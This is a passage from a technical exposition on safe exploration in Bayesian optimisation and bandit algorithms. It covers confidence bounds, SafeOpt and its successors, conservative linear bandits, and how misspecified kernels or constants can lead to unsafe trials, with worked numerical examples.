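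The norm also shows why the trials need to vary all the features. If all 50 trials had been of (1,1) and λ were 1, the norm for (1,1) would be 0.14, but the norm for (1,−1) would still be 1.41, as it was before any trial. This is because the readings would have determined the sum of the two coefficients but not their difference.

### A bound from a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process needs no list of features, because the kernel k determines how much each trial contributes to the prediction. Assume an average of zero before any data. After t trials, the prediction and variance at x are

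μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ(Kₜ + λI)⁻¹yₜ

σₜ²(x) = k(x,x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ(Kₜ + λI)⁻¹kₜ(x).

The vector yₜ contains the readings, and kₜ(x) contains the kernel values between x and each tried action. The matrix Kₜ contains the kernel values between every pair of tried actions, and λ is now the variance of the noise. The prediction is a weighted sum of the readings. Its variance is the prior variance k(x,x) minus an amount that depends on how closely the kernel relates x to the tried actions.

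With a single trial the matrices become ordinary numbers. Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, write the squared exponential kernel with a factor of one half in the exponent, which for one dimension gives

k(x,x′) = ν·exp(−(x − x′)²/(2l²)).

This is the earlier form with the lengthscale multiplied by √2. Let the prior variance ν and lengthscale l be 1, the noise variance 0.01 and the threshold h = 0. The agent has one reading, 1.5 at x = 0. At x = 0.5, the kernel value is exp(−0.125) = 0.88, so the prediction is 0.88 × 1.5/1.01 = 1.31. The variance is 1 − 0.88²/1.01 = 0.23, and the standard deviation is 0.48.

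| Action | Prediction | Standard deviation | Lower bound, β = 2 | Lower bound, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.48 | +0.35 (permitted) | −0.12 (refused) |
| x = 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.69 (refused) | −1.49 (refused) |

All the predictions are well above the threshold, but the agent may try x = 0.5 only when the multiplier β is 2. It may then move up to 0.66 from the tried action, whereas with β = 3 it may move only up to 0.46.

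The variance does not depend on the values of the readings. If the reading at x = 0 had been −5, the standard deviation at 0.5 would still be 0.48. A surprising result changes the prediction but does not widen the margin unless somebody also revises the kernel or β.

### One bound for every action and every trial

Under the Gaussian model, the true value at a given setting is more than two standard deviations below the prediction with a probability of 2.3 per cent. That may sound acceptable for one setting, but a machine with 2,500 settings would on average have 57 where the lower bound is too high. Any harmful setting among them may look safe to the agent, which searches through all the settings for ones it may try. Safety proofs therefore require

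P(f(x) ≥ ℓₜ(x) for every x and every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

If the event in brackets occurs, no trial can be harmful, because the agent takes xₜ only when ℓₜ(xₜ) ≥ h. A separate guarantee for each x would not be enough.

One way to get this joint guarantee is to divide the permitted failure probability δ among all the statements that must hold. If δ is 5 per cent, each of the 2,500 settings gets 0.002 per cent, which requires β = 4.1 under a normal distribution. If the bounds must also hold over 100 trials, each share is a hundred times smaller, and β rises to about 5.1. If the number of trials is unlimited, trial t can get a fraction 6/(π²t²) of δ, since these fractions add up to 1.

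A continuous range has infinitely many actions. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk et al., 2026) divides the failure probability among the points of a grid and adds a term for how much the error can change between grid points. A finer grid reduces this term but needs a larger β. With linear features, no grid is needed because the same θ determines the value of every action. If the true θ is inside the ellipsoid, the lower bounds for all actions hold at once.

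### What β must contain

So far the probabilities have assumed that f itself is a random draw from the Gaussian process. The safety proofs of Sui and colleagues make no such assumption. In them f is fixed but unknown, and only the noise is random, so β has to account for how rough f might be. Jagdt and colleagues give a formula that can be written as

βₜ = B + (R/√λ)·√(2(Gₜ + ln(1/δ))), with Gₜ = ½ ln det(I + Kₜ/λ).

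B is the upper limit on the RKHS norm of f. It appears outside the root because even exact readings leave an error of up to B standard deviations. R sets the scale of the noise. Extreme noise values must be no more likely than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Noise that never exceeds R in size also qualifies. The failure probability δ enters only through a logarithm, so making δ much smaller widens the bound only slightly.

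Gₜ is the information gain, which measures how much the agent learns about f from the readings under the Gaussian model. In the example with one reading at x = 0, it is ½ ln 101 = 2.31. Repeating the same action would add only 0.34, because the agent already knows that value fairly well. A trial at 0.5 would add 1.59, and a trial far away would add another 2.31. A larger information gain raises β because the readings then affect the estimate in more independent ways, each of which noise can distort. The standard deviation usually falls at the same time, so a larger β doesn't necessarily widen the margin.

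Suppose B = 2, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 in this example. Then β = 2 + √(2 × (2.31 + 3.00)) = 5.26, well above the 2 or 3 in the table. The lower bound at x = 0.5 drops to −1.20, and the agent may move only 0.26 from the tried action. Reducing δ to 0.001 would raise β to 6.29, so a guarantee fifty times stricter adds about one standard deviation to the margin.

Other versions use the maximum information gain γₜ, the largest gain that any t trials could produce. Analysts can calculate it, or a limit on it, before there are any data. Fiedler and colleagues identify a 2017 result by Chowdhury and Gopalan as the one most often used to analyse algorithms like SafeOpt:

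βₜ = B + R·√(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

This version sets the λ of the Gaussian process to at least 1, so it does not apply directly to the example. Jagdt and colleagues note that bounds calculated from the actual data are typically less conservative. The formula that Sui and colleagues used in 2015 shows how large the difference can be. They write the multiplier as √βₜ, and with B again as the limit on the norm itself,

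βₜ = 2B² + 300γₜ ln³(t/δ).

In the example, the multiplier √βₜ is about 136. The standard deviation at the tried action is 0.1, so the lower bound there would be around −12. With that reading alone, the agent could not certify even the action it had just tried. Fiedler and colleagues report that implementations have replaced such formulas with fixed multipliers like 2 or 3, which carry no guarantee.

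Khezeli and Bitar use a similar formula for linear features:

βₜ = R·√(n ln((1 + tM²/λ)/δ)) + √λ·S.

n is the number of features, M is the length of the longest feature vector, and S is an upper limit on the length of θ. S corresponds to the limit on the RKHS norm, and the term under the root corresponds to the information gain. For the 50 trials above, with λ = 0.01, M = √2, S = 3 and δ = 0.05, β is 5.2. The lower bound on the value of (1,1) is then 1.32 instead of 1.95.

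These formulas all take B or S as given. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) proposes estimating the RKHS norm from how quickly the approximation error falls as data accumulate. An exploring agent would need safely collected data for this estimate before it had a bound for judging which actions are safe.

### Separating ignorance from noise

Multiplying both B and the allowance for noise by the standard deviation σₜ(x) makes the bound looser than necessary. Far from the data, σₜ(x) is large because the agent has not explored there, and this inflates the allowance for noise too. Teutsch and colleagues instead calculate two separate margins. The first is B times the part of the standard deviation that comes from missing data. The second covers noise and depends on the weights that the prediction at x gives to the readings, since noise can affect the prediction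 only through them. Far from all trials, these weights are close to zero, and so is the noise margin.

In the example, with 100 candidate actions, the missing-data margin at x = 0.5 is 0.94 and the noise margin is 0.38. The lower bound is −0.01, compared with −1.20 from the single multiplier, and the agent may move about 0.49 instead of 0.26. In simulations with up to 1,000 randomly placed readings, Teutsch and colleagues found that their margins were smaller in every setting than those from an established bound by Abbasi-Yadkori, and that the advantage grew with the number of input dimensions.

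However, their proof treats the tried actions as fixed. An exploring agent chooses each action based on earlier noisy readings, which Jagdt and colleagues' formula allows for. The tighter margins therefore need a further argument to support the same guarantee in safe exploration.

If the designer knows only the noise's variance and cannot rule out frequent extreme values, the multiplier in the noise margin rises from 4.4 to 81 in this example. The multiplier then grows with the square root of the number of candidate actions instead of the square root of that number's logarithm.

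### The cost of calculating a bound

Using a Gaussian process requires solving a system of equations with one row per observation. The computation time grows with the cube of the number of observations, so ten times as many observations take about a thousand times as long. This is hardly a problem when an engineer tunes a controller in a few dozen trials, but it is a serious one for a robot that takes a reading at every step and has a slow processor.

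Jagdt and colleagues reduce the computation by approximating the kernel with a fixed number of sine and cosine features, so the data matrix V stays the same size as observations are added. They found that existing fast approximations had no bound that holds for all inputs at once. Their approximation has such a bound, but it includes extra terms for the part of f that the features cannot represent.

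Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a weighted average of nearby readings. In its simplest form, the estimate at a state s is the plain average of the N readings within a distance b, the bandwidth. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is below

L·b + (R/N)·√(1 + N)·√(2 ln(2|S|·√(1 + N)/δ))

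for every state and every time step. Here |S| is the number of states, and the 2 in front of it is there because the agent estimates both reward and safety. The term L·b covers the bias from averaging over neighbours, since a state within distance b can differ from s by at most that much. The rest covers noise and shrinks as N grows. The proof requires a known Lipschitz constant but no limit on an RKHS norm.

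For a grid of 400 cells, Murali and colleagues used L = 0.08, b = 1, R = 0.04 and δ = 0.05. One reading in range gives a margin of 0.33, ten give 0.14 and a hundred give 0.10. No amount of data can bring it below 0.08. With no readings in range, the margin is infinite, and the agent has to certify the state with the Lipschitz rule, starting from the lower bound of a state nearer to its data.

The calculation is fast because the states form a finite list. For each state, the program stores three running sums: the weighted readings, the weights and the squared weights. A new reading changes these sums only for states within the bandwidth b. With unit spacing and b = 1, these are the cell itself and its four neighbours, so the update time does not grow with the number of readings.

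In a simulation with terrain data from Mars, the exploration phase of Murali and colleagues' algorithm, which uses the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, took 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for an algorithm that uses Gaussian processes. The two algorithms also have different rules for when to stop exploring, so the estimator may not account for the whole difference. The faster method needs more trials to expand its safe set. A smaller bandwidth would reduce its permanent bias but leave fewer readings to average at each state. Gaussian processes are therefore better suited to tasks where each trial is expensive or risky, such as medical treatment, while the Nadaraya-Watson bound is better suited to long runs on limited hardware.

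## Widening the set of permitted actions one trial at a time

Each trial changes the lower confidence bounds of untried actions, which can make new actions permissible. In the Gaussian-process example, the agent had one reading of 1.5 at x = 0, and the threshold was 0. With β = 2 it could try x = 0.5 but not x = 1, where the lower bound was −0.69. Suppose it now tries x = 0.5 and reads 1.4. At x = 1 the prediction rises from 0.90 to 1.03, and the standard deviation falls from 0.80 to 0.34. The lower bound becomes 1.03 − 2 × 0.34 = +0.35, so the agent may try x = 1 next. The end of its permitted range moves from 0.66 to about 1.15.

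The trial at x = 0.5 makes x = 1 permissible only if the reading is at least 1.16. A reading of 1.0 would be well above the threshold, but the lower bound at x = 1 would still be −0.24, because a fall from 1.5 to 1.0 suggests a further fall.

An agent that repeats this step needs a rule for choosing its next trial. The methods below provide one for bandit problems, where an action does not affect later choices.

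### SafeOpt step by step

SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, starts with a finite list of actions, a Gaussian process, a Lipschitz constant L, a safety threshold h and a seed set. It uses a single function f for both reward and safety, so it looks for the action with the highest f and never knowingly takes one with f below h. Each round has five steps:

1. For every action, compute the interval μ(x) ± β·σ(x) and keep only the part that lies inside all earlier intervals for that action. The ends of what remains are the lower bound ℓ(x) and the upper bound u(x), which can only get closer together. The interval of a seed action starts at h, so the agent may always take it.
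2. Update the safe set. An action x′ belongs to it if ℓ(x) − L·d(x,x′) ≥ h for some action x in the previous safe set.
3. Find the possible maximisers. These are the safe actions whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set. No other safe action can be the best one.
4. Find the expanders. A safe action x is an expander if u(x) − L·d(x,x′) ≥ h for at least one action x′ outside the safe set. If f(x) turned out to be as high as the data allow, the agent could then certify x′.
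5. Among the possible maximisers and expanders, take the action with the widest interval, and add the reading to the data.

The agent spends no trials on a safe action that is neither a possible maximiser nor an expander, however uncertain its value is.

Sui and colleagues note that the agent can also certify actions by their own lower bounds, and that in practice it can do without L. The fourth step then needs a different test. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) add an imaginary noise-free reading of u(x) at x, recompute the bounds and check whether any new action would become permissible.

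With this version, the example works out as follows for four candidate actions:

| Action | Bounds after the trial at x = 0 | Bounds after the trial at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 1.29 to 1.68 | 1.29 to 1.68 |
| x = 0.5 | 0.35 to 2.27 | 1.20 to 1.59 |
| x = 1 | −0.69 to 2.50 | 0.35 to 1.71 |
| x = 1.5 | −1.41 to 2.37 | −0.75 to 1.96 |

After the first trial, the safe set contains x = 0 and x = 0.5. Both are possible maximisers, since their upper bounds exceed the best lower bound of 1.29. Only x = 0.5 is an expander, because a reading of 2.27 at x = 0.5 would make x = 1 permissible, whereas a reading of 1.68 at x = 0 would leave the lower bound for x = 1 too low, at −0.57. The interval at x = 0.5 is also wider, so the agent tries that action. In the next round it tries x = 1, which has the lowest prediction of the three permitted actions but the widest interval. Its upper bound of 1.71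 means it could still be the best.

### Why the best action may stay out of reach

The agent can certify an action only from actions that are already in the safe set. Suppose eight neighbouring positions of a dial have the values below, with h = 5 and L = 1 per position:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5.5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

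The seed is position 1. Even with exact readings, the agent can certify only positions 2, 3 and 4. Position 4 is 0.5 above the threshold, which certifies only settings within half a position, and no other setting is that close. The agent will therefore settle on position 1 and never find position 8. All eight positions are safe, so a stretch where the value is only slightly above the threshold can stop the agent even when there is no harmful region.

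Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best reachable action. They imagine that the agent knows f to within ε for every action in its safe set, adds every action it can then certify as safe, and repeats until there are no more to add. In the example, position 4 would already be unreachable with ε = 0.1, because its guaranteed value would be 8 − 0.1 − 3 = 4.9.

Their theorem assumes that the seeds are safe, that f satisfies the limits on its RKHS norm and Lipschitz constant, and that the noise is bounded. With β from their 2015 formula, there is then a probability of at least 1 − δ that every action the agent takes has f(xₜ) ≥ h and that, from some trial t* onwards, the safe action with the highest lower bound has a value within ε of the best reachable value. If any of the assumed limits is wrong, the agent may take harmful actions.

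The second statement follows from how the agent chooses its trials. While the safe set stays the same, repeated trials shrink the widest interval among the expanders and possible maximisers. Once all the expanders have intervals narrower than ε, either the next trial enlarges the safe set or the agent has already certified everything it can reach. Once all the possible maximisers have intervals narrower than ε, the agent knows the best action in its safe set to within ε. There are only finitely many actions to add, so the process ends.

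The number of trials t* is the smallest t that satisfies

t ≥ C·(N + 1)·β²γ/ε², with C = 8/ln(1 + 1/λ).

N is the number of actions the agent could reach with exact knowledge, γ is the maximum information gain and λ is the noise variance. With N = 1,000, λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, t* is more than 170,000 times β²γ. No engineer or doctor could carry out that many trials. The theorem shows that the search eventually succeeds, but only experiments can show whether it succeeds within a few dozen trials.

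### The first experiments

In 2015, Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with two other algorithms. GP-UCB ignores safety and takes the action with the highest upper confidence bound. SAFE-UCB applies the same rule only to actions in the safe set, which it builds as SafeOpt does.

The first test used 100 random functions drawn from a Gaussian process on a 50 by 50 grid. The two safe algorithms, SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB, were started from 100 different safe points on each function. After 100 trials, SafeOpt had on average come closer than SAFE-UCB to the best value that could be reached safely. Both very rarely took an action whose value was below the threshold. GP-UCB did so repeatedly, but because it could cross unsafe regions, it also found better actions than any that could be reached safely.

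SAFE-UCB falls behind because it can get stuck. Suppose the threshold is 5, L is 1 per position, and the agent knows that its best setting has a value between 7.9 and 8.1. A setting at the edge of the safe set has a value between 5.2 and 6.5, and an untried setting next to it leads to much better ones. If the value at the edge is 6.5, the agent can certify everything within 1.5 positions, including that neighbour. But SAFE-UCB will never try the edge setting again, because the setting's upper bound is below 7.9. It chooses actions only by their possible reward, regardless of which other actions a trial might make available. SafeOpt tries the edge setting because it is an expander with a wide interval.

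The functions in this test matched the algorithm's assumptions exactly. The other two tests used real data. One used MovieLens-100k, in which 943 users rated some of 1,682 films from 1 to 5. Sui and colleagues described each film by 20 numbers derived from the ratings of a group of training users, and modelled a new user's rating as a weighted sum of these numbers. The threshold was the average of all ratings, and the algorithms could recommend only films that the user had rated. One user's seed was *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. The user had rated GP-UCB's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, below it.

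The third test, on spinal cord therapy, used data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, in 126 electrode configurations. Four numbers gave the positions of the electrodes, and f was the resulting leg muscle activity. GP-UCB soon chose a configuration below the threshold, while SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB explored a large part of the reachable set safely. However, Sui and colleagues had fitted the kernel to the recorded stimulations, so the agent began with knowledge that nobody has before the first trial on a new kind of patient.

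On the real data, the two safe algorithms performed similarly. SafeOpt reached slightly more films than SAFE-UCB, and in the spinal test the actions they took had very similar average values. These experiments therefore support restricting trials to a safe set much more strongly than they support using expanders.

### Tuning a flying robot

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause were the first to use SafeOpt on a real robot, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 quadrotor. Its controller had two adjustable gains, numbers that set how strongly it reacted to position errors and to speed. The drone had to move one metre sideways and was scored over five seconds on its errors and on how much control it used. The agent could choose among 10,000 combinations of gains, some of which would certainly have caused a crash.

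The seed was a stable but poor controller. The threshold had to be somewhat below its performance, or the agent could not have certified any neighbouring combination of gains. Berkenkamp and colleagues set the kernel's lengthscale to 0.05 for both gains, whose range was 0.7, and used β = 2. They did not use a Lipschitz constant.

In 30 flights, the agent found a controller that responded quickly and smoothly, and it never tried a combination below the threshold. The first few trials were close to the seed, the next ones were further apart and widened the safe set, and the last ones concentrated on the best region. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, an ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have started with both gains at 0.1, because the model is least certain there, and the controller with those gains is unstable.

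Performance is often a poor measure of safety. A controller that reacts strongly may follow its target closely on average but still overshoot and exceed the motors' limits. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) therefore separate the reward f from one or more safety functions g₁, g₂, …, each of which must stay at or above zero. One could be the robot's smallest distance from an obstacle during a flight. The agent may take an action only if the lower bounds of all the safety functions allow it. The bounds of f determine which actions are possible maximisers, and the bounds of the safety functions determine which are expanders. Among these candidates, the agent tries the one with the widest interval for any function, and a single flight measures every function.

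In a second experiment, the agent tuned a more complex controller and again stayed within the safety limits. Without those limits, it searched a larger range of settings and eventually tried an unsafe one.

The 2016 paper also deals with situations that the agent cannot choose, such as a low battery or a required flying speed. The kernel compares both settings and situations, so flights in one situation help predict which settings are safe in another. The guarantee holds only if the agent knows at least one safe setting for each situation it meets. If it knows of none, it can stop and ask an expert.

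The practical version by Berkenkamp and colleagues does not use the Lipschitz constant. The agent is still safe with high probability if β follows the theory, but they could not prove that it explores everything it can reach. A constant β such as 2 roughly limits the probability of failure in each trial instead of over the whole search. They also kept the kernel's parameters fixed during the search, because refitting them to data that the search has selected can produce confidence intervals that miss the true function.

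### Spending fewer trials on the edge

SafeOpt may use many trials on the boundary of the safe set even when the best action is in the middle. StageOpt, a 2018 successor, first expands the safe set and then optimises within it, but it still explores regions that may be irrelevant to the optimum.

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) reverses the order with an algorithm called GoOSE. An ordinary optimiser that takes no account of safety first proposes an action. If the action is in the safe set, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent tries safe actions that could help to certify the proposed action, or an intermediate one leading to it, until it has certified the proposal or found that it cannot. If it cannot, it excludes the action and the optimiser proposes another.

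GoOSE keeps two sets of actions. The first contains those certified safe by the lower bounds on f, and the agent takes only these. The second contains every action that would be reachable if f were as high as its upper bounds allow, and the optimiser may propose only these. As data accumulate, the first set grows and the second shrinks.

GoOSE has the same kind of safety guarantee as SafeOpt. It may explore the whole reachable set, but only if the optimiser keeps proposing actions that require it. Turchetta and colleagues tested it with GP-UCB as the optimiser on 40 random functions of one variable and 10 functions of two. Its average regret fell faster than that of SafeOpt or StageOpt, especially with two variables, where the boundary of the safe set has more points that are irrelevant to the optimum. The functions again came from the model that the algorithms assumed, and all three algorithms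 used β = 3 instead of the theoretical value.

SafeOpt is also inefficient because it chooses the action with the widest interval. Suppose two unrelated expanders A and B have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, and readings at A have a noise standard deviation of 10, compared with 0.1 at B. One trial at B would reduce B's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.1, whereas one at A would reduce A's only from 1 to 0.995. SafeOpt would still try A about 300 times before trying B.

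In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) measure a trial's usefulness directly, by calculating how much a reading at a safe action x is expected to reduce the uncertainty about whether an action z outside the safe set is safe. The agent looks for the pair with the largest reduction and tries x. In the example above, it would account for the low noise at B. A second criterion measures how much a trial would reveal about the highest value of f, and the full algorithm combines the two.

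This method doesn't need a Lipschitz constant or a finite list of actions, so it can search a continuous range directly. Bottero and colleagues prove that it is safe with high probability and learns the value of the safe optimum to any desired accuracy. They also report that it needed less data than earlier methods in their experiments. The advantage is clearest when the noise differs between actions, as it does here.

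### Safe linear bandits

SafeOpt's theorem concerns the action that the agent recommends at the end, not the reward it loses before then. Khezeli and Bitar point out that algorithms of this type had no proven upper bound on their total regret. They prove one for the linear model f(x) = θᵀx when the agent can choose any point in an ellipsoid. A point could be a mixture of several treatments.

Their algorithm, Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation (SEGE), starts with a baseline action whose value is known to be at least b₀, where b₀ is above the threshold h. The difference b₀ − h is what the agent may lose in any one trial. It spends this on mixtures of the form

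(1 − ρ)·(safe action) + ρ·(random action).

Because f is linear, the value of the mixture is the same mixture of the two values. If the permitted actions form a disc of radius r and θ has a length of at most S, no two actions can differ in value by more than 2rS. The mixture is therefore safe as long as

ρ ≤ (b₀ − h)/(2rS).

This requires no data, so the agent can safely take small steps in every direction from the first trial. The method does not work for a catalogue of separate items, such as films, because combining half of one film with half of another does not produce a third film in the catalogue.

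In later rounds, the agent calculates the action that would be best if its current estimate of θ were correct. It takes this action if the action's lower confidence bound is at least h and the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix V is at least c√t, for a chosen constant c. This eigenvalue measures the amount of data in the least explored direction. If either condition fails, the agent explores with another mixture. Once any action has a lower bound of at least b₀, the agent replaces the baseline with the action whose lower bound is highest.

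The expected regret after T rounds is at most a constant times √T·ln T. The agent explores in a number of rounds proportional to √T, and each adds a bounded amount of regret. In the other rounds, the regret is proportional to the squared error of the estimate, which falls like ln t/√t, so it adds up to about √T·ln T. Lower bounds for linear bandits without any safety requirement already grow like √T, so requiring safety hardly changes the long-run growth rate, though it increases the constant and the regret in the early rounds.

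Khezeli and Bitar's simulation shows how large this loss can be. The actions form a disc of radius 1 around (1, 1), and θ = (0.6, 0.8). The best action is worth 2.40, the baseline 2.24, and the threshold is 80 per cent of the baseline, or 1.79. With S = 1, the formula gives ρ = 0.224. An exploratory trial around the baseline is then worth 2.05 on average and never less than 1.83. Compared with the best action, an agent that always took the baseline would lose 0.16 per round, while one that explores loses 0.35 per exploratory round but explores less and less often. In all 250 runs, SEGE stayed above the threshold in every round.

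The safety guarantee applies to each round separately, with a permitted failure probability δₜ in round t. In the simulation, δₜ was proportional to 1/t² and summed to 0.1 over all rounds, so the probability that every round was safe was at least 90 per cent. The regret bound still holds for this choice of δₜ.

### Earning a budget for risky trials

The baseline requirement of Kazerouni and colleagues applies only to total reward, so the agent can prepare for risky trials by following the baseline first. Each round in which it does so adds a fraction α of the baseline's reward to the amount it can risk losing later.

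Suppose the baseline earns r per round, and the agent wants to try an action with a lower confidence bound of ℓ. After k baseline rounds, the guaranteed total including the new trial is kr + ℓ, and the required total is (1 − α)(k + 1)r. The agent therefore needs

k ≥ ((1 − α)r − ℓ)/(αr).

With r = 10, this gives the following numbers of baseline rounds before the trial:

| Lower bound of the new action | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 |
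|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The algorithm, conservative linear UCB (CLUCB), applies this rule in every round. It first finds the action with the highest upper confidence bound. It then computes the lowest total reward that this action and all earlier non-baseline actions could have, given the current confidence region for θ, and adds the known reward from all earlier baseline rounds. If the sum meets the requirement, it takes that action. Otherwise it follows the baseline.

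Learning also increases the budget, because the agent recalculates the guaranteed value of its past trials in each round. For example, if α = 0.1 and the agent tries an action with a lower bound of 0 in round 10, the guaranteed total is 90, exactly the required amount. If the reading and later calculations raise that action's lower bound to 9, the total becomes 99. This is the amount required after 11 rounds, so the agent may try another action with a lower bound of 0 in round 11. If the first action's lower bound had stayed at 0, the agent would have had to return to the baseline.

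CLUCB calculates a single lower bound for the whole sum instead of adding up separate lower bounds for each action. Adding separate bounds would be more cautious than necessary, because it could use a different worst-case θ for each action even though only one θ can be true.

In this version, the baseline rounds add to the agent's budget, but CLUCB does not use their readings to update its estimate of θ because the baseline's reward is already known. Kazerouni and colleagues also describe a version for an unknown baseline reward that does use these readings, and its regret grows at the same rate.

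The price of safety is easy to separate from the rest of the regret:

regret of CLUCB ≤ regret of ordinary linear UCB in the non-baseline rounds + n·Δ,

where n is the number of baseline rounds and Δ the most that the baseline loses in a round compared with the best action. The first term grows like √T·ln T. Kazerouni and colleagues prove that n stays below a limit that does not depend on T, so the agent eventually stops needing the baseline. In the earlier bound of Wu and colleagues, for bandits without shared features, the cost of caution kept growing with time.

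The limit on n is roughly proportional to 1/(Δₘᵢₙ + α·rₘᵢₙ), where Δₘᵢₙ is the least the baseline loses in a round and rₘᵢₙ is the least it earns. If the baseline is sometimes optimal, so that Δₘᵢₙ = 0, halving α approximately doubles the limit. A poor baseline lowers the limit, because good new actions then quickly earn a surplus. As with SafeOpt, the constants are very large. For two features, a noise level of 0.1, α = 0.1, a baseline that earns at least 0.5 and moderate values for the other quantities, the limit is about a million rounds, so the loss from caution is finite but could still be more than a company would accept.

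In the first round the agent has no budget yet, so it can try a new action only if the lower bound on that action's reward is at least 1 − α times the baseline's reward. The reserve in the 2026 work on contrast certificates acts as an initial budget that relaxes this restriction.

Khezeli and Bitar also ran CLUCB in their simulation. Early in learning, it fell below the threshold for single rounds, as its requirement allows, but its regret grew more slowly at first than SEGE's. An agent that earns at least (1 − α) times the baseline in every round also meets CLUCB's requirement on the total, but the reverse is not true. SEGE therefore starts more slowly because it has to meet the stricter requirement.

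## When the assumed similarity is wrong

A lower confidence bound is only as reliable as the kernel, features or limits used to compute it. If one of these is wrong, the agent still computes a bound, compares it with the threshold and acts on the result. No step of the calculation fails, so the first sign of the error may be a harmful trial.

### A function that varies faster than assumed

In the Gaussian-process example, the agent had one reading of 1.5 at x = 0 and a threshold of 0. It assumed a lengthscale of 1 and used β = 2. Suppose the true lengthscale is 0.5. The kernel value between 0 and 0.5 is then exp(−0.5) = 0.61 instead of 0.88, which changes the results for x = 0.5:

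| Lengthscale | Prediction | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Probability that f(0.5) is below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (assumed) | 1.31 | 0.48 | +0.35 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 (true) | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.69 | 13% |

The agent permits x = 0.5, although with the correct kernel it could not have certified anything beyond x = 0.33. The trial will probably go well anyway, which makes the error hard to notice. A reading of 1.4 would even seem to confirm the wrong model, which predicted 1.31. That reading would also raise the agent's lower bound at x = 1 to +0.35, so the agent would try x = 1 next. With the true lengthscale, that bound is −0.88, and f(1) has a 21 per cent probability of being below the threshold.

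Fiedler and colleagues tested a wrong similarity assumption on random functions by giving an otherwise correctly configured algorithm a lengthscale four times too long. The algorithm made unsafe trials, but the paper's figures for how often are inconsistent. It reports unsafe trials in 12.57 per cent of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 per cent) on the function with the worst result, and the overall rate cannot be higher than the worst function's rate.

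A Lipschitz constant that is too small causes the same kind of error. In the earlier example, the agent had a reading of 5.4 with noise of at most 0.4, and the threshold was 2. With L = 1.5, it could take any action within a distance of 2. If the true constant is 3, only actions within a distance of 1 are certain to be safe, and an action at distance 2 could have a value of −1.

The agent can detect this error from its readings, since no reading at distance d should be below 5 − 1.5d − 0.4 if the assumptions hold. At distance 2 this limit is 1.6, and any reading below it means the agent has just done harm. At distance 1 the limit is 3.1, so a reading of 2.9 would prove the assumptions wrong while the true value was still at least 2.5, which is safe. An agent that takes shorter steps than its assumptions allow has a better chance of detecting the error before it does harm, but it needs more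 trials, and a sudden drop in value can still cause harm without warning.

### Parts that are safe alone but not together

In the linear example, the agent tried (1,0) and (0,1) 25 times each, estimated their values as 2 and 0.8, and computed a lower bound of 1.95 for the untried action (1,1). Let the threshold be 0, and suppose the two features are doses of two drugs that interact:

f(x₁,x₂) = 2x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 4x₁x₂

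Each drug alone is harmless, but the combination has a value of −1.2. The product x₁x₂ is zero whenever the patient gets only one drug, so single-drug trials can never reveal the last term. More of these trials make the agent more confident in the wrong answer. After 2,500 trials of each drug, the margin has shrunk from 0.85 to 0.085, and the lower bound for the combination has risen to about 2.7.

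The designer can add x₁x₂ as a third feature. The data contain no information about its coefficient, so only the regularisation λ limits the uncertainty. With λ = 0.01, the margin for (1,1) grows to 30. The agent correctly refuses the combination, but it still has no safe way to learn about the interaction.

The agent can try both drugs together if somebody knows how strong their interaction could be. Suppose the interaction's coefficient is at most 5 in absolute value. At (0.3, 0.3), the estimate without the interaction is 0.84, with a margin of 0.25. The interaction can subtract at most 5 × 0.09 = 0.45, so the value is at least 0.14 and the agent may give both drugs at this dose. Because of the noise, it would need about 70 such trials to detect the interaction reliably. The limit of 5 has to come from pharmacology, since trials of the separate drugs can't supply it. Even a model with every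 pairwise interaction can miss an effect that appears only when a patient takes three drugs together.

### What happens with β = 2

Even with the right kernel, the fixed multiplier β that most implementations of SafeOpt use to set the width of their confidence intervals can be too small. Fiedler and colleagues tested β = 2 on 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function, they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set, and checked whether the whole function lay within two standard deviations of the prediction. On average, 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function failed this check.

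The standard deviation across the 100 functions was 3,882, which is larger than the average. Since each count must lie between 0 and 10,000, this spread means that the bound failed on most data sets for some functions and on hardly any for many others. An engineer with one machine does not know which kind of function describes the machine. However, the average probably overstates the danger to an exploring agent. Fiedler and colleagues took readings from only a quarter of the range on which they checked the bound, and an error far from all the data does no harm if the agent never goes there.

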